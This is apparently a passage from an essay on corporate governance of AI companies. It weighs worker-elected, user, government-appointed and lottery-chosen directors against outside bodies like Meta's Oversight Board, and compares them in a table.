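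Participants in both exercises said how a chatbot should behave, while a board decides how fast to build the next model and whether to release it. People care a great deal about those decisions too. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 64% of them feared that people would lose their jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. Principles for a chatbot's answers would do little about that. The survey gave Anthropic useful information, but Anthropic has no obligation to act on it.

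A company could give randomly chosen people real power by putting a few of them on its board. They would have the same legal duties as the other directors and might have to learn about a cyberattack, a share offering and a safety test in the same month. Many people could do the job with time, pay and an independent adviser. But they would still depend heavily on whoever taught them, which at first would probably be the company's managers.

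Letting a randomly chosen panel select directors would be more practical. The Foundation or the Trust could publish a shortlist, and the panel could question the candidates and pick one. A panel can also be much larger than a board. A panel of 100 people drawn at random from the world's population would have less than a one in a billion chance (0.809¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from Africa, compared with 9.7% for a board of eleven drawn the same way. Whoever wrote the shortlist would keep a lot of power, so the panel would need the right to reject every candidate.

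### An outside body with its own powers

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta on whether a particular post stays on Facebook or Instagram, but it does not choose Meta's directors. Even if it did, Mark Zuckerberg's shares would let him ignore them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the Oversight Board's structure. Meta pays into a trust, which funds a separate company that hires the members. Meta appoints the trustees, but a committee of existing members proposes new members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice.

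By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 non-binding recommendations to Meta. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, says Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or part, by the Board's own count. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, by Meta's count. Neither figure shows how many changes Meta would have made anyway. Still, the public can read the decisions and check whether a post was restored, but can learn much less about a typical request from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

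The Oversight Board's weakness is that it depends on Meta for money. Meta told members that it might stop funding them after 2028, and had already made significant cuts, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. It had also been sending them fewer cases. In May 2026, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would fund the board through 2028. Heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* reports that the extra funding was $13 million. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back if it dislikes a decision. But members who want the board to survive know that Meta can decline to make the next payment.

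An AI company could avoid the problem by paying for several decades up front. The OpenAI Foundation could do so without asking the company's managers. A $1 billion endowment would be less than 1% of what the foundation's OpenAI shares were worth in October 2025, and it would probably support a much larger staff than the part-time committee has now.

Schuett and colleagues compare ethics boards inside and outside a company. An internal board gets information more easily, but managers or directors can disband it. An external board can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding, but it still cannot physically stop a release. The worst legal consequence for a company that ignores it is a claim for breach of contract, so a small penalty would not deter a company from releasing a product worth billions. Schuett and colleagues also recommend that members lose their seats only for a special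 reason and by a special majority, and never because of a decision they made. The members of OpenAI's committee seem to have weaker protection, since their fellow directors at the Foundation can vote to remove them.

Advisory bodies can fail when companies don't take them seriously. Google closed its outside AI council a week after announcing it in 2019, amid protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 members of the ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations warned the public, but members can resign only once, and their departure left Axon without its critics.

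Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. They ask for funding that a company cannot withdraw, members from around the world, and fixed terms that end early only for serious cause. They criticize Anthropic's Trust for its secret agreement, its one-year terms and its little-understood shareholder override. They also wrote in July that the Trust's directors held a majority of Anthropic's board, but that stopped being true when Jay Kreps resigned in May. Their error somewhat supports their complaint, since even specialists in oversight no longer knew who controlled the board.

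Their colleague Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, proposes rights for users and outside enforcement of the principles Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. All three would like AI companies to adopt something close to their own institution, which has been seeking work with companies other than Meta. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported in July that no other company had publicly shown interest. Meta has not moved forward with the legal changes that such work would need, according to Quartz (2026).

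Another proposal, which The Living Library reposted, is for leading AI companies to build an internal court. It would interpret the vague rules that models follow, and its rulings would become precedent. That might make a chatbot's behaviour more consistent and easier to understand. But the judges would work for the company, so the court would not make the company accountable to anyone else.

Decisions about posts are also easier to review than decisions about models. Meta can restore a wrongly removed post a month later with limited harm, but if an AI company releases a model that helps people attack hospitals, a ruling a month later is too late. The Oversight Board's rules require at least eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and, outside an emergency, two days' notice for remote ones. An outside body that reviewed releases would always have to work at the faster pace, and it could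 not publish its full reasons while they described a weakness that criminals could still use.

### How the methods compare

The table judges each method in the form that seems most workable at OpenAI or Anthropic.

| | Worker election | User seats | Government appointment | Panel chosen by lot | Outside body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | Strong among staff | Weak unless users vote | Strong among that country's voters | A fair chance of selection, but no vote | Weak, since the company sets it up |
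| Accountability | Staff can vote directors out | Weak | Government can replace directors | Weak after selection | Published reasons, but no public vote |
| Expertise | High on AI | High on how people use it | Depends on the appointee | Low at first | As high as its recruitment |
| Speed | Good | Good | Good once in office | Slow, but fast enough to choose directors | Slow unless it has full-time staff |
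| Secrecy | Good | Manageable with a few seats | Good within one country | Poor for secret material | Conflicts with publishing reasons |
| Reach beyond one country | Limited | Potentially wide | Limited | Potentially worldwide | Potentially worldwide |

Staff and governments can hold directors to account most effectively because both can remove a director, but they also have the strongest interests of their own. Employees of AI companies own shares, and governments want weapons, surveillance and an advantage over rivals. A random panel would have fewer such interests, but it would disband after choosing directors, and the public could not punish its members for choosing badly. This makes it hard to find a method that keeps directors both independent and accountable. A board could mix methods so that no single group could remove every mission-appointed director, though the directors might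 then spend much of their time arguing for the groups that chose them.

A panel of 100 people from 40 countries would be better suited to choosing directors than to making their decisions. A decision about whether to release a model depends on secret test results and may be needed within days, so such a panel couldn't make it. Choosing a director happens only a few times a year and requires much less secret information. The panel could ask candidates what would make them delay a profitable model, how they would find out what managers had left out, and whether they had ever opposed a chief executive. It might favour a charming candidate over a competent one, as boards sometimes do.

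A seat for workers or users would be most useful for information. It needs very little authority behind it, because one director cannot outvote the others, but it needs access to the committee that reviews models. An outside body could be most useful for recurring questions that allow time for a published answer, such as whether a company has kept a safety promise or should accept a certain kind of military work. If OpenAI had asked such a body to rule on whether its Superalignment team was getting the computing power it had been promised, employees and the public might have had an answer while the team still existed.

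Any of these changes would require the present directors and trustees to give up some power, and they have little reason to volunteer. Outsiders have the best chance of persuading them when the company needs something. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained OpenAI's safety commitments because the company wanted to restructure. If OpenAI wanted to change that agreement before selling shares, they could ask for an elected or publicly chosen director in return. Anthropic has already completed its offering, so it has less need to bargain. But its trustees regularly have places to fill, and they could try using a public panel for a single appointment. Kreps's seat on the board was empty long enough that a panel could easily have met the candidates.
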